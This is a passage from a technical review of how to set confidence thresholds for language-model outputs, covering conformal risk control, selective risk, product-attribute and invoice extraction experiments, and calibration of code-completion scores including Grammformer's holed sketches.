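The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) specifies that the expectation is an average over both the draw of the calibration sample and the next case. A shop that draws an unlucky sample can therefore have an error rate above the target for as long as it uses that threshold. In one of the 2022 experiments, software marked gut polyps in medical images with a target of missing at most 10% of each polyp's area on average. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage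 points, so many splits exceeded 10%.

The rule also limits wrong weights as a share of all products, including those left blank, but customers see only the published weights. If the shop publishes only 20% of the generated weights, an overall error rate of 5% allows a quarter of the published weights to be wrong.

Replacing this loss with selective risk breaks the proof, which requires that a stricter threshold never increases the loss. Selective risk can rise when the threshold does. Among the ten weights in the earlier example, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 removes the yoga mat, whose weight was right, and keeps the casserole, whose weight was wrong, so selective risk rises from one in seven to one in six. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when a loss can rise with the threshold, the rule can miss its target by almost any amount.

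Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, extends the method to selective risk by adding an allowance for how unstable the threshold is. The allowance is

$$\beta = \frac{2\max(\alpha, 1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1},$$

where $K$ is the largest number of places that the threshold moves in the ranking when one case is left out. With 1,000 cases, a 5% target and an average $K$ of 10, $\beta$ is 1.9 percentage points, so Angelopoulos's limit on selective risk is 6.9%. A score that ranks errors well tends to keep $K$ small, and resampling the data gives an estimate of it. Wang and colleagues object that such an estimate carries no general guarantee of its own. They also point out that $\beta$ is an allowance on a loss averaged over all cases, which by itself only limits selective risk to the target plus $\beta$ divided by coverage. At 50% coverage the limit would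 be 8.8%.

### Stability-compensated calibration

Wang and colleagues' own method aims for the exact target. They first prove that the existing rule they tested on TriviaQA can fail even under ideal conditions. They constructed an artificial population, took samples of 25 cases with a target of 20%, and calculated the result for every possible combination of counts. The error rate among accepted cases was 20.8%, which is only slightly above the target but disproves the guarantee that the rule's creators had claimed.

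The replacement works in two stages on separate data. The first stage finds a clearly safe threshold, called the anchor, and certifies a margin for it. The margin is coverage multiplied by the gap between the target and the error rate. For example, an anchor that accepts half of all cases with a 10% error rate, against a target of 20%, has a margin of 0.05. The second stage may lower the threshold to accept a limited number of further cases. The limit is low enough that the margin would offset the added errors even if every added answer were wrong. With 1,000 calibration cases and a certified margin of 0.05, the limit is 62 cases.

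The first stage succeeds with 95% confidence. When it does, the procedure guarantees that selective risk, averaged over second-stage samples, meets the target.

Wang and colleagues tested the method with four Qwen models on three question sets, using targets from 5% to 30% and 100 random splits of the data. For the multiple-choice sets, the score measured how evenly the model spread its probability over the options. For TriviaQA, it was the mean log-probability of the answer. The anchor accepted 67% of answers on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice set, with Qwen2.5-32B and a target of 20%. The better of the method's two versions accepted 78%, with an error rate of 7.8%.

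Learn then Test did better with the same number of labels. It accepted 99.9% of the answers with an error rate of 16.0%, which is within the target. Across all 60 combinations of model, question set and target, it accepted more answers than the new method in 51 and fewer in six. It also certifies the threshold that the system will use, instead of an average over possible thresholds. On this evidence, Learn then Test is the better choice for a team that sets a threshold once and keeps it. Wang and colleagues claim no practical advantage over it.

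Neither method could make up for a weak model. On TriviaQA the models got between 39% and 55% of the questions wrong. With a target error rate of 5% and almost 6,000 labels, Learn then Test accepted no answers from three of the models and 0.4% from the fourth. With a target of 20% it accepted between 28% and 58%. The scores ranked answers reasonably well, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.84, but the highest-scoring answers still included too many errors.

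### Test cases in place of reference answers

Program code poses a different problem for calibration because a task can have many correct programs, and comparing them with one reference solution would reject most of them. *Task Abstention for Large Language Models in Code Generation* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore labels its calibration tasks by running generated programs on test cases. It counts a task as too hard for a model if the probability that three random attempts all fail is above 0.2. This standard is lenient, since up to 58% of the model's programs for a task can be wrong before the task counts as too hard.

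For a new task, their system has the model write 64 programs and 64 test cases. It discards test cases that crash too many programs or produce widely scattered outputs, because these are often invalid inputs. It then groups programs that give identical outputs on the remaining tests. If no group is large enough, the system refuses the task. Learn then Test sets the thresholds, with a target risk of 0.2 and 90% confidence.

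Zhou and colleagues tested four code models on two sets of Python problems, HumanEval and MBPP, using 60% of each set for calibration. With Qwen2.5-Coder on MBPP, the system met its target by refusing 30% of the tasks. Meeting the target with a threshold on perplexity, which depends only on token likelihoods, required refusing more than 80%. On HumanEval, 73% of the tasks that the system refused with this model were in fact too hard, compared with 22% of those refused using perplexity. Running the code evidently provides information that likelihood lacks, although generating and executing 64 programs takes far more computation than reading the probabilities of one.

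The guarantee limits the average risk over all tasks, with each refused task counted as zero risk. This is weaker than the limit Zhou and colleagues describe, which is on the risk of failing an accepted task. A system that refuses 80% of tasks would meet the target of 0.2 even if it failed every task it accepted. A system that refuses 30% could meet the target with an average risk as high as 0.29 among accepted tasks.

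### Making the score readable as a probability

None of these methods needs calibrated scores, because they use only how the scores rank the cases. The shop can apply any strictly increasing function to its scores without changing the risk-coverage curve.

Temperature scaling is a standard way to calibrate the scores. It divides the logarithm of each score's odds by a number $T$, which the shop chooses so that the rescaled scores best fit the outcomes in a labelled sample. If $T$ is 2, a score of 0.90 becomes 0.75 and a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81. A threshold of 0.75 on the rescaled scores accepts the same products as 0.90 did on the original ones, but 0.75 can now serve as an estimate of the probability that a weight with this score is right.

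That is still useful, because Chow's rule and the comparison with a rule-based default both need a probability.

Temperature scaling leaves the ranking unchanged only when the shop applies it to the finished score. The usual version adjusts the probabilities of all candidate tokens before the shop computes the score, and this can reorder the outputs. Suppose the token in one output has a probability of 0.60 and 40 alternatives have 0.01 each, while the token in another output has 0.55 and a single alternative has 0.45. With $T = 2$, the first token's probability falls to 0.16 and the second's to 0.53, which reverses their order. When the ranking changes, the shop has to draw a new risk-coverage curve.

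Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never gets a lower probability. It starts from the outcomes in score order, with 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and averages neighbours wherever the sequence goes down. For the ten weights in the earlier example, the bookcase gets 0, the five highest-scoring products get 1, and the blender, tent, yoga mat and casserole all get 0.5. Because of these ties, no threshold on the new scale can accept the yoga mat and reject the tent. The five values of 1 also show how badly the method overfits a small sample. Temperature scaling estimates only one number, so it needs much less data, but it can't correct a distortion with a more complicated shape.

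### One threshold or several

A single threshold can meet its target overall while the error rate for some products is much higher. If 95% of the published weights have an error rate of 0.5%, and the other 5%, all for garden furniture, have an error rate of 10%, the overall rate is just under 1%. A single threshold also treats fields unequally when some kinds of token routinely score higher than others, as digits do compared with words. Separate thresholds solve both problems, and systems at Amazon and Google use them.

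Separate thresholds require more labels because each group needs its own evidence. With 20 product categories, certifying an error rate of at most 1% in each takes 20 × 299, or 5,980, accepted values without an error. If the shop wants 95% confidence that all 20 thresholds are safe together, it needs 597 per category, or 11,940 in total. If it can label only 1,200 accepted values, a single threshold could pass the 1% test with up to six errors. Divided equally, the same labels leave 60 per category, enough to certify an error rate of at most 5% if none of the 60 is wrong.

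A reasonable compromise is to set separate thresholds for the few categories with plenty of data or unusually costly errors and to pool the rest. The shop should define the groups before it looks at the errors in the calibration sample, because otherwise it could choose a grouping that makes the results look good. Rescaling the scores separately for each category and then applying a common threshold takes as much data as setting separate thresholds, and it changes the overall ranking by moving whole categories up or down relative to one another.

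### What the sample has to represent

All these guarantees assume that the calibration cases and future cases come from the same distribution. Learn then Test and selection with guaranteed risk also require the cases to be drawn independently. Conformal risk control requires only exchangeability, a slightly weaker condition in which every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally probable. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026), which refines that method, also requires the model to stay fixed. If the shop changes its model or prompt, it has to calibrate again.

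The shop's most convenient sample is the products whose suppliers provided weights, but this violates the assumption because the shop wants to fill in weights for the other products. Suppliers who leave out weights may also write poor descriptions, so the model will probably make more errors on their products. A better sample would be randomly chosen products with missing weights, which an employee then weighs. Near-duplicates are also a problem, because if the 299 accepted values include one casserole in ten colours, those ten results are close to a single observation.

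Zhou and colleagues set thresholds on MBPP and applied them to HumanEval to test what happens when the distributions differ. They report no significant decline. For three of the four models, the share of justified refusals fell by less than six percentage points or rose. For Qwen2.5-Coder, however, it fell from 73% to 41%. Some of that drop may be chance, since HumanEval has only 164 problems, but nothing in the calibration data indicated that it would happen.

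## Experiments on product attributes and document fields

Amazon has the same problem as the shop, but with millions of product attributes in its catalogue for a model to fill in. Running a large model on all of them would be too expensive, so Mansoori and colleagues tested whether they could use the mean log-probability of a small model's answer to pick out the cases worth passing to a larger one.

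### Product attributes at Amazon

For the small model, the team fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on about 9 million examples. It received a product's title, description and specifications, and generated either a value in the required format or "no value". The test set had about 408,000 English cases labelled by people. An answer counted as right if it matched the label apart from capitals and punctuation, or if a separate judge model rated the two as equivalent.

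About 21% of the small model's values were wrong, and the mean log-probability separated right values from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.74. The AUROC for "no value" outputs was 0.72, but a threshold was less useful for them. Only 12% of these outputs were wrong, and 47% of the wrong ones had a geometric mean probability above 0.90, as did 75% of the right ones. Even among "no value" outputs that scored below 0.82, about two thirds were right.

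Fine-tuning improved the score as well as the answers. Before it, the AUROC was only 0.63 for values and 0.61 for "no value".

The score was also more useful for some types of attribute than for others. The last column below shows how many values would go to the larger model if every type had the same threshold, a mean log-probability of −0.05 (a geometric mean probability of 0.95).

| Type of attribute | Wrong values | AUROC | Sent to the fallback |
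|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no (boolean) | 19.0% | 0.78 | 14.5% |
| Choice from a list | 15.5% | 0.74 | 27.8% |
| Number with a unit | 21.6% | 0.86 | 32.1% |
| Number without a unit | 19.7% | 0.86 | 22.8% |
| Free text | 21.5% | 0.72 | 48.3% |

The model was wrong about as often on yes/no attributes as on free text, but the threshold sent more than three times as many text values to the fallback. One likely reason is that a text value, unlike a yes/no answer, can be phrased in several ways, and the model splits its probability among them.

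Wrong yes/no values can score very high. Of all the yes/no values, 19% were wrong, but only 1.3% had a geometric mean below 0.86. Even if all of those were wrong, more than nine in ten errors scored 0.86 or higher. The scores still rank yes/no values fairly well, but a useful threshold has to be very close to 1.

### What the larger model added

Mansoori and colleagues then gave each type its own threshold, set so that about 20% of that type's values would go to the fallback, Qwen3-235B-A22B. Expressed as geometric means, the thresholds ranged from 0.87 for free text to 0.98 for yes/no values. The system kept all of the small model's "no value" outputs.

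| | Small model alone | Large model alone | Small model with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of values | 0.791 | 0.755 | 0.815 |
| Recall of values | 0.902 | 0.677 | 0.862 |
| Precision of "no value" | 0.883 | 0.388 | 0.645 |
| Recall of "no value" | 0.306 | 0.576 | 0.469 |
| Sent to the large model | 0% | 100% | 19.3% |
| Relative cost | 1 | 19.8 | 4.6 |

Precision is the share of outputs of a given kind that were right. Recall is the share of cases needing that kind of output that the system got right. A single threshold for all values reached almost the same precision, but it sent 26.4% of cases to the large model and cost 6.0 times as much as the small model alone. The published costs appear to leave out the small model's first attempt at the cases it passes on. Including it raises the published cost figure of 4.6 to about 4.8.

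The large model was a weak fallback. On its own it was less precise than the small model, presumably because the small model had learned from fine-tuning how Amazon's catalogue records values. The large model also answered "no value" far too often, which explains the drop in precision from 0.883 to 0.645. Judging by the precision and recall figures, only about 43% of the "no value" outputs it added were right.

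They also imply that, in every 1,000 cases, the small model alone emits about 196 wrong values and 7 wrong blanks, while the system with the fallback emits about 162 wrong values and 45 wrong blanks. The number of right outputs, counting both values and blanks, hardly changes, going from 797 to 793, although the system costs more than four times as much. The benefit is a less harmful mix of errors. If a wrong value costs 10 euros and a needless blank 1 euro, as in the shop's first example, the change saves about 300 euros per 1,000 cases, before computing costs. If both errors cost the same, the change brings a slight loss. Leaving low-scoring values blank might achieve part of the gain at no extra cost.

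Most of the benefit came from sending the lowest-scoring cases to the large model. Sending 10.9% of cases raised precision to 0.809, about three quarters of the improvement from sending 19.3%. The equal quotas are easy to set because they depend only on how the scores are distributed, but they don't account for the score being a better indicator of errors in numbers than in text. A team that knew its costs could probably do better with unequal quotas.

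Nobody compared the Amazon study's judge model with human judges, so the study's absolute error rates are uncertain. *Beyond Exact Match* (2026), another study of product attributes, found that how answers were scored affected results more than the choice of model or prompt. Comparisons within the Amazon study are more reliable because the same judge scored every system, but its precision of 0.815 is hard to compare with figures from other studies.

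### Likelihood on invoices

Kumar compared several confidence scores on DocILE, a public collection of real business invoices. GPT-4o extracted the fields, and 73% of its values were right. Kumar's own system, ExtractConf, trains a classifier on 1,072 labelled fields to predict whether a value is right. The test set had 267 fields.

| Confidence score | AUROC | AURC |
|---|---|---|
| Mean log-probability | 0.705 | 0.145 |
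| Confidence stated by the model | 0.692 | 0.146 |
| Agreement among five samples | 0.744 | 0.138 |
| Classifier using likelihood and entropy | 0.880 | 0.076 |
| Classifier using text-recognition signals | 0.896 | 0.079 |
| Classifier using all 40 features | 0.928 | 0.043 |

Kumar concludes that the first three scores can't reliably separate trustworthy values from the rest, because they accept nearly everything at practical thresholds. But Kumar based this conclusion on a threshold of 0.5, which he did not choose from labelled data. The calibration error of 0.245 implies that the likelihood scores averaged about 0.98, so almost any value would pass at 0.5. A threshold near 0.98 would have withheld many values. The AURC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, was 0.145 for likelihood and 0.27 for a random ordering, so likelihood was a mediocre but useful way to rank the values.

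The result for the fourth score is the best reason not to dismiss likelihood. Its classifier used 14 features of the token probabilities, plus the field type. For each of two extraction calls, the features included the mean log-probability, the minimum, the spread, and the entropy, which measures how widely the model distributed its probability over possible tokens. In the casserole example, the geometric mean was 0.88 and the minimum was 0.30. Given both, a classifier can learn that one doubtful digit matters in an amount but one unusual word in an address may not.

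However, the classifier had labelled examples, a second reading of the invoice and the field type, all of which the plain mean lacked. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the increase from 0.705 to 0.880. A shop that trained a classifier on the likelihoods from a single call might see a smaller improvement.

The test set is also small, with only 71 wrong values. An AUROC of about 0.7 therefore has a margin of error of about ±0.07, and the order of the first three scores could easily change in another sample. Kumar also argues that text-recognition signals beat likelihood, citing scores of 0.896 and 0.880. That difference is within the margin of error too, and the likelihood classifier did slightly better on AURC.

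Two of the headline results can't be right as stated. Kumar reports 99.1% accuracy at 80% coverage, which means accepting 214 of the 267 fields. Only 196 of the 267 values are right, so accuracy at that coverage can't exceed 92%. The AURC of 0.043 is also too low, because with 27% of values wrong and an AUROC of 0.928, no ordering of the fields gives an AURC below about 0.056. The AUROC figures may still be correct.

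GPT-4o's likelihoods were too high on these invoices, but a model's likelihoods can also be too low. *Conformal Prediction for Risk-Controlled Medical Entity Extraction Across Clinical Domains* (2026) used the geometric mean to score 110,664 items that GPT-4.1 extracted from the labels of 1,000 drugs. The model got 97.7% of them right, and in most sections of the labels its scores were lower than its accuracy. Drug labels are formulaic, which probably made the task easier than the probabilities suggested. Despite this underconfidence, no threshold could reduce the error rate from 2.3% to 1%, which suggests that even the highest-scoring items included too many errors.

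### When the source is unreadable

As in the earlier example of a misread weight, a language model can copy a text-recognition error and assign it a high likelihood. The recognition software may not tell the model how uncertain the reading was. Suppose an invoice shows a total of 1,830.00, with a crease through the 8. The software assigns a probability of 0.55 to a 3 and 0.45 to an 8, but passes only "1,330.00" to the model.

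A model that reads the image directly avoids this handover but can make a similar mistake. According to *When Low CER is Not Enough* (2026), a study of historical Uruguayan documents, such models combine what is visible with what they have learned about language. This helps them read slightly damaged text but can lead them to invent text on badly damaged pages. For example, the last digit of a price might be so smudged that it could equally be a 5 or a 9. If prices on similar invoices end in 9 thirty times as often as in 5, a model can reasonably give the 9 a probability of 30/31, or about 0.97. It will usually be right, and its scores may be well calibrated over ordinary invoices. But when the price actually ends in 5, the model will be wrong with the same high confidence.

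*Seeing is Believing?* (2025) introduced a benchmark of identity cards, invoices and prescriptions with simulated blur, low contrast and covered areas. Its labels mark which parts of each image can be read reliably, so testers can distinguish values a model read from values it guessed correctly.

The document features in ExtractConf recover some of the information lost in text recognition. They include the recognition software's confidence in the region around the value, the sharpness of the image there, and whether the extracted value appears in the recognised text. For the creased invoice, the software's confidence score of 0.55 would be a clear warning. None of these features would help detect the error if the model chose the net total instead of the gross total from a sharp page.

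To catch that kind of error, Kumar compares two readings of the invoice. One call asks for each field in turn, which makes the model more likely to fill every field. The other asks for whatever values stand out. If the two readings give different values, or take the value from different parts of the page, the classifier can lower the score. Adding the second call raised the AUROC from 0.911 to 0.928, again a small difference for a test of this size.

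A much larger experiment supports using document signals. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a similar system for the Singapore bank OCBC with two models, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, on about 5,100 DocILE fields per model. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.74 and 0.70, respectively. Agreement among five samples did no better, at 0.73 and 0.66, because the models often returned the same wrong value every time. A classifier that combined stated confidence with signals from the document and a check against the other model reached 0.91 for both models.

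The features included how legible the text was and whether the value was where that field normally appears. To judge the position, the system looks up earlier documents with a similar layout. The number of relevant earlier examples was the most influential feature, so a new supplier's first invoice benefits least. The bank expects to send such documents to a person.

Jin and colleagues also measured what share of fields could be approved automatically using each score, with an error rate of at most 10%. With stated confidence, the share was 1.6% for Qwen and 0.1% for Gemini. With the classifier, it was 39% and 43%, and choosing the higher-scoring value when the two models disagreed raised it to 49%. As with the TriviaQA answers, a passable AUROC was not enough to meet a strict error target. Only about half of the extracted values were right, and too many of the wrong ones had top confidence.

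The study describes log-probabilities as weak but did not measure them, so it can't show whether adding likelihood to the document signals would have increased coverage further.

### Scoring fields without log-probabilities

Some providers don't return token probabilities. CONSTRUCT, the method in *Real-Time Trustworthiness Scoring for LLM Structured Outputs and Data Extraction* (Goh and Mueller, 2026), works without them by using a second model to check the output. It requires no training or labelled examples.

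The second model receives the original prompt, the document and the finished record in five parallel calls. In one call, it rates the record as a whole. In two others, it rates every field, once from 0 to 100 and once on a five-step scale from "likely incorrect" to "certain". In the last two, it lists the fields that look wrong and then rates the record. A listed field gets a value of 0.1 and any other field 0.9. CONSTRUCT rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1, then averages each field's two ratings and two list values to get its final score.

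In one example, an investor called Crestview could sell its stake "in us". GPT-4.1-mini left the company field empty and entered "us" as a location. The location scored 0.19 and the empty company field 0.05. This shows that the method can also catch a wrong "no value", which was hard to detect from likelihood in the Amazon study. The method only produces scores from 0.05 to 0.95, so a threshold of 0.97 would reject every field. The scores are meant for ranking fields for review, not as probabilities.

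Goh and Mueller tested CONSTRUCT on financial news, personal data, insurance claims and data tables, with outputs from five models. They used GPT-4.1-mini to check all the outputs, including those from stronger models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For individual fields, CONSTRUCT had a higher AUROC than a judge model, whether the judge rated all fields in one call or each field in a separate call. Removing any one of CONSTRUCT's five calls lowered its overall AUROC by 3% to 6%.

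The study tested likelihood only on whole records, so it does not establish that CONSTRUCT beats likelihood for individual fields. Likelihood's results on whole records varied widely between models. Errors are hard to detect from an average over a whole record, especially in the personal data set, where each record has 56 fields and most are empty. One doubtful digit in a card number barely changes an average that also includes dozens of easily predicted nulls. The experiments also exclude likelihood for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which did not return it.

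Both authors work for Cleanlab, the company behind CONSTRUCT, so an independent comparison would be valuable. The method also adds five calls, whereas likelihood is produced with the answer. CONSTRUCT can't repair an unreadable source either. If text recognition misreads a total as "1,330.00", the checking model will find that the extracted total matches the recognised text.

### An insurance prototype with a threshold of 0.7

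In *Leveraging LLMs for Unstructured Claims Data Analysis*, Lieberthal, Tran and colleagues (2026) built a prototype that turns medical notes, phone transcripts and other claim documents into variables for actuaries, such as injury severity and litigation risk. It first extracts details from each document, then combines them for the whole claim. The model's output includes a confidence between 0 and 1 for each result. Both stages have a default confidence threshold of 0.7, and a person reviews any result below it. For some variables, the model can also output "unknown".

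Two pharmacists reviewed the output for 20 synthetic claims and gave it average ratings of 4.0 and 4.2 out of 5. The study reports more than 95% agreement with the experts for confidence scores above 0.85, and about 85% for scores between 0.70 and 0.85. It describes lower scores as correctly flagged but gives no agreement rate for them, which is needed to judge the threshold. Much of the review might be unnecessary if agreement below 0.70 were still 80%, whereas a drop to 40% would make the threshold look sensible.

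The agreement figures are hard to interpret because the pharmacists rated ten general qualities of each claim's output, such as accuracy and reasoning, rather than each extracted variable. Their ratings differed by at least two points in 38 of 200 cases. Language models also wrote the notes and transcripts, which therefore lacked the bad scans and odd abbreviations of real files. Lieberthal and colleagues advise insurers to test the system on their own claims before using it.

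The threshold should also reflect how good the reviewers are. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) extends Chow's rule to reviewers who make mistakes. If an error costs $L$, a review costs $c$, and the value is still wrong after review with probability $r$, then review is worthwhile when the probability $q$ that the value is right satisfies

$$q < 1 - r - \frac{c}{L}.$$

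Suppose an error costs 100 euros, a review costs 5 euros and 5% of reviewed values are still wrong. The threshold is then 0.90. For a less important field where an error costs 10 euros, it falls to 0.45. A threshold of 0.7 for every field would be too low for the first and too high for the second. With perfect reviewers, 0.7 is right only if a review costs 30% as much as an error. Reviewers are unlikely to be perfect on matters of judgement such as litigation risk, and if they leave 10% of values wrong, 0.7 is right only if a review costs 20% as much as an error.

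### Errors that share a document

Errors in fields from the same document are not independent. A crumpled receipt can cause errors in the date, the total and the tax together. GPT-5's errors clustered in this way on Goh and Mueller's personal data set, where it got 97.9% of the fields right. If the errors were independent, about 30% of the 56-field records would be free of errors, but 46% were.

*Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction* (Gurram, 2026) measured how this clustering affects thresholds. Claude Sonnet 5 extracted 13,859 fields from the text of 800 receipts, 49% of them correctly. Because of the clustering, the calibration fields provided only about as much evidence as half as many independent fields. So if the shop took its values from receipts like these, its earlier minimum of 299 error-free values would rise to roughly 600.

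If a team chooses a classifier's threshold on the same fields used to train it, the classifier looks better than it is because it was trained on their answers. In an earlier run with about 6,900 fields and a target error rate of 10%, this procedure accepted 42% of fields with an error rate of 12.7%. It missed the target in 95% of 40 random splits. When Gurram trained the classifier on one set of documents and chose the threshold on another, it accepted 27% of fields with an error rate of 9.2%.

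Tied scores also make it harder to set a useful threshold. A processing step once failed without warning and left one of the five signals at zero for every field. The number of distinct scores dropped from 1,702 to 257, and hundreds of fields shared the same high scores, so no threshold could separate them. Zeroing the same signal in the intact data cut the share of certifiable fields from 3.0% to 0.1%. Stated confidence is prone to ties, and Claude Haiku 4.5 used only 13 different values. Token likelihoods rarely tie, which is a practical advantage even when they rank fields no better than stated confidence does.

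Coverage depended heavily on the kind of guarantee. With a 10% error target that only had to hold on average, the final system accepted 32% of fields, although the error rate exceeded 10% in almost half of the splits. With a simpler score and a 90%-confidence guarantee that treated fields as independent, coverage was 17%. When the guarantee treated each document as one observation, coverage was 6%, and the system could accept nothing in 19 of the 40 splits. This last guarantee also concerns the average error rate per document, so the figures aren't fully comparable. Still, 800 receipts appear to be too few for a guarantee this strong.

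When Gurram added separate thresholds for each type of field to the trained classifier, they reduced coverage or caused it to miss the target, because the classifier already took the field type into account. Separate thresholds had helped at Amazon because they corrected for differences between field types that the raw likelihood ignored.

The choice of model mattered at least as much. On the same collection of receipts, the AUROC of stated confidence was 0.85 for Claude Sonnet 5, 0.68 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.61 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Kumar's results for GPT-4o alone are therefore a poor guide to how well another model's scores will separate correct values from wrong ones.

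Wrong labels can distort all of these measurements. Three people rechecked 149 fields that Gurram's system had accepted and found only two errors, or 1.3%, although the automatic labels put the error rate close to 10%. Overall, 21% of the errors flagged by the automatic labels were right values. Correcting for that share would only reduce 10% to about 8%, so the share was probably higher among accepted fields. This is plausible because a right value with a wrong label will often have a high score and look like a confident error. Goh and Mueller found mislabelled answers in every public data set of this kind that they examined, including an examination date recorded as a date of birth. Some of the confident errors counted as failures of likelihood may therefore be mistakes in the labels.

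These experiments show the value of likelihood much more clearly for catalogue attributes than for scanned documents. Amazon's test set is large enough to show that the score ranks values moderately well and works best on numbers. For scanned documents, Kumar measured likelihood on only 71 wrong values, while Gurram and Jin et al. had thousands of errors but no likelihoods. A better test would add log-probabilities to document signals on several thousand fields with checked labels, and keep all fields from the same document in one split.

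## Experiments on names, types and gaps in program code

A developer can run generated code to see whether it works, so errors are easier to count than in a catalogue or on invoices. The fallback can also be much smaller, because a tool can leave one name blank or mark it as doubtful and still supply the rest of the line.

### Does likely code work?

Spiess, Gros and colleagues (2024), in *Calibration and Correctness of Language Models for Code*, had three models complete one line in each of 1,988 functions from popular Python projects. A line counted as right if the project's tests passed, which happened for 29% to 33% of lines, depending on the model. Among lines whose tokens had a mean probability above 0.90, 52% passed. These lines were right more often, but a threshold of 0.90 would still have accepted almost as many wrong lines as right ones. One buggy line, in a function for clearing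 jobs, scored 0.91.

The models were well calibrated for single tokens, which is what their training optimises, but this does not show that they are well calibrated for whether a whole line passes its tests. About half of the passing lines from GPT-3.5 differed from what the original programmer wrote, so a low likelihood for the original wording is weak evidence about whether the code works.

The best way to combine the token probabilities also depended on the task. The table gives the expected calibration error for GPT-3.5 on single lines and on two sets of short functions.

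| Task | Passed the tests | Error of the mean probability | Error of the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line in a real project | 33% | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| HumanEval functions | 65% | 0.23 | 0.63 |
| MBPP functions | 72% | 0.14 | 0.71 |

The mean was far too high for single lines. The product was far too low for functions, which have many more tokens.

Spiess and colleagues then corrected the scores with Platt scaling, which works like temperature scaling but can also shift all scores up or down. Averaged over all their tests, the calibration error fell from 0.32 to 0.03. This improvement is less meaningful than it looks, because Platt scaling can make even a score that contains no information well calibrated. It does so by giving every output roughly the average pass rate, which is useless for choosing between outputs.

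They therefore also report a skill score, based on the average squared difference between each score and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Skill is the fraction by which a score reduces this difference compared with always predicting the average pass rate, so 0 means no improvement and 1 is perfect. After scaling, GPT-3.5's likelihoods had a skill of 0.07 to 0.08 on single lines. The product reached 0.15 on HumanEval, but neither score had a skill above 0.03 on one-line bug fixes. The German weather service regards 0.05 as the minimum for a good forecast, so the results for single lines are respectable but modest.

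The correction has to be fitted on the task it will be used for. When Spiess and colleagues fitted it on single lines and applied it to whole functions, the average skill score fell from 0.12 to −1.28, far worse than always predicting the average success rate. A team that uses one model for both tasks needs a labelled sample of each.

The three models, GPT-3.5, Codex and CodeGen2, are several generations old, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. More recent work also casts doubt on using likelihood alone. Zhou and colleagues found perplexity a poor guide in tests on whole coding tasks, and *SPLASH* (2026), which looks for vulnerabilities in generated programs, argues that a high mean log-probability is weak evidence that code is secure. Insecure habits are common in public code, so a model may reproduce them with high likelihood.

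### Leaving a hole

Withholding a whole line wastes the parts that the model could predict. Suppose a developer has just typed the first of these two lines, which stores the first argument given to a program:

```
target = sys.argv[1]
ID = sys.argv[2]
```

The right-hand side of the second line is easy to guess, but nothing in the file suggests the name `ID`. A model that writes from left to right has to choose the name first. In one experiment, the standard model reused the name `target` and then wrote an unrelated line of code that replaced slashes. A version that could stop early wrote only `target =`, which was already wrong.

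Guo, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Complete Code with Sketches*, gave the first full treatment of this problem. Their model, Grammformer, produced `<identifier> = sys.argv[2]`, where the first item is a hole for the developer to fill. It builds a line from the grammar of the programming language, starting with a general form and replacing one gap at a time. Some of the steps in this example were:

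```
<left> = <right>
<identifier> = <value> [ <subscript> ]
<identifier> = <object> . argv [ <integer> ]
<identifier> = <identifier> . argv [ 2 ]
<identifier> = sys . argv [ 2 ]
```

At each step, one part of Grammformer selects a gap to fill or ends the process, and another part fills the selected gap. Any gaps left at the end become holes, so Grammformer can skip a name and continue with the rest of the line.

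Training such a model is difficult because no large collection of code with holes exists. Guo and colleagues first trained the writing part to fill gaps in random order, using about two million files each of C# and Python. They then used reinforcement learning to teach the model when to stop. This raised or lowered the probability of a sketch depending on whether it earned a higher or lower reward than the best earlier version of the model did.

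Half of the reward was a measure called RegexAcc. It treats each hole as matching any non-empty text and compares the sketch with the real line:

$$\text{RegexAcc} = \text{match} \times \frac{\text{tokens in the sketch, not counting holes}}{\text{tokens in the real line}},$$

where match is 1 if the sketch fits the real line and 0 otherwise. The sketch above contains seven of the eight tokens in `ID = sys.argv[2]`, so it scores 0.875. Any wrong token reduces the score to zero. The other half of the reward gave partial credit for overlapping text, because RegexAcc is zero for most early attempts and offers little to learn from.

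RegexAcc implies a probability threshold for filling each hole. If the other seven tokens in an eight-token line are right, leaving the name out scores 0.875, while guessing it scores 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so guessing raises the expected score only if $p$ exceeds 0.875. If the line had only one other token, the threshold would be 0.5, because a wrong guess would lose less credit. RegexAcc does not, however, penalize a wrong line more than an empty suggestion. Both score zero, although a developer has to read and delete the wrong line.

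Guo and colleagues tested the models on 318,000 C# statements and 362,000 Python statements. Length is the average number of tokens suggested.

| Model | C# RegexAcc | C# length | Python RegexAcc | Python length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard left-to-right | 0.42 | 7.1 | 0.17 | 5.8 |
| Left-to-right, can stop early | 0.45 | 5.3 | 0.20 | 3.0 |
| Grammformer | 0.47 | 7.5 | 0.21 | 6.1 |

Grammformer scores slightly higher in RegexAcc than the model that stops early. Its main advantage is that it supplies much more of the line, twice as much in Python.

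The researchers also tried a fixed likelihood threshold. This version filled gaps in random order and stopped when the probability of the sketch fell below a cut-off chosen on separate data. On C#, it reached a RegexAcc of 0.45 with an average length of 5.8 tokens. A Grammformer trained on RegexAcc alone scored 0.51 with sketches of the same average length. The learned decision clearly beat the threshold, but the comparison favours Grammformer because the threshold version couldn't fill the easy gaps first, and its cut-off applied to the whole sketch, so one improbable name could end the process. A separate threshold for each gap might have done better.

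Some of Grammformer's holes were useless. For a line that set `workers` to three times the number of processors, it suggested only `<identifier> = <string>`. It also made confident errors, such as generating code for the bottom border of a frame when the next line should have drawn the top. Guo and colleagues did not test the sketches with developers, and they call for user studies of how people weigh accuracy against completeness.

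### Marking the doubtful parts

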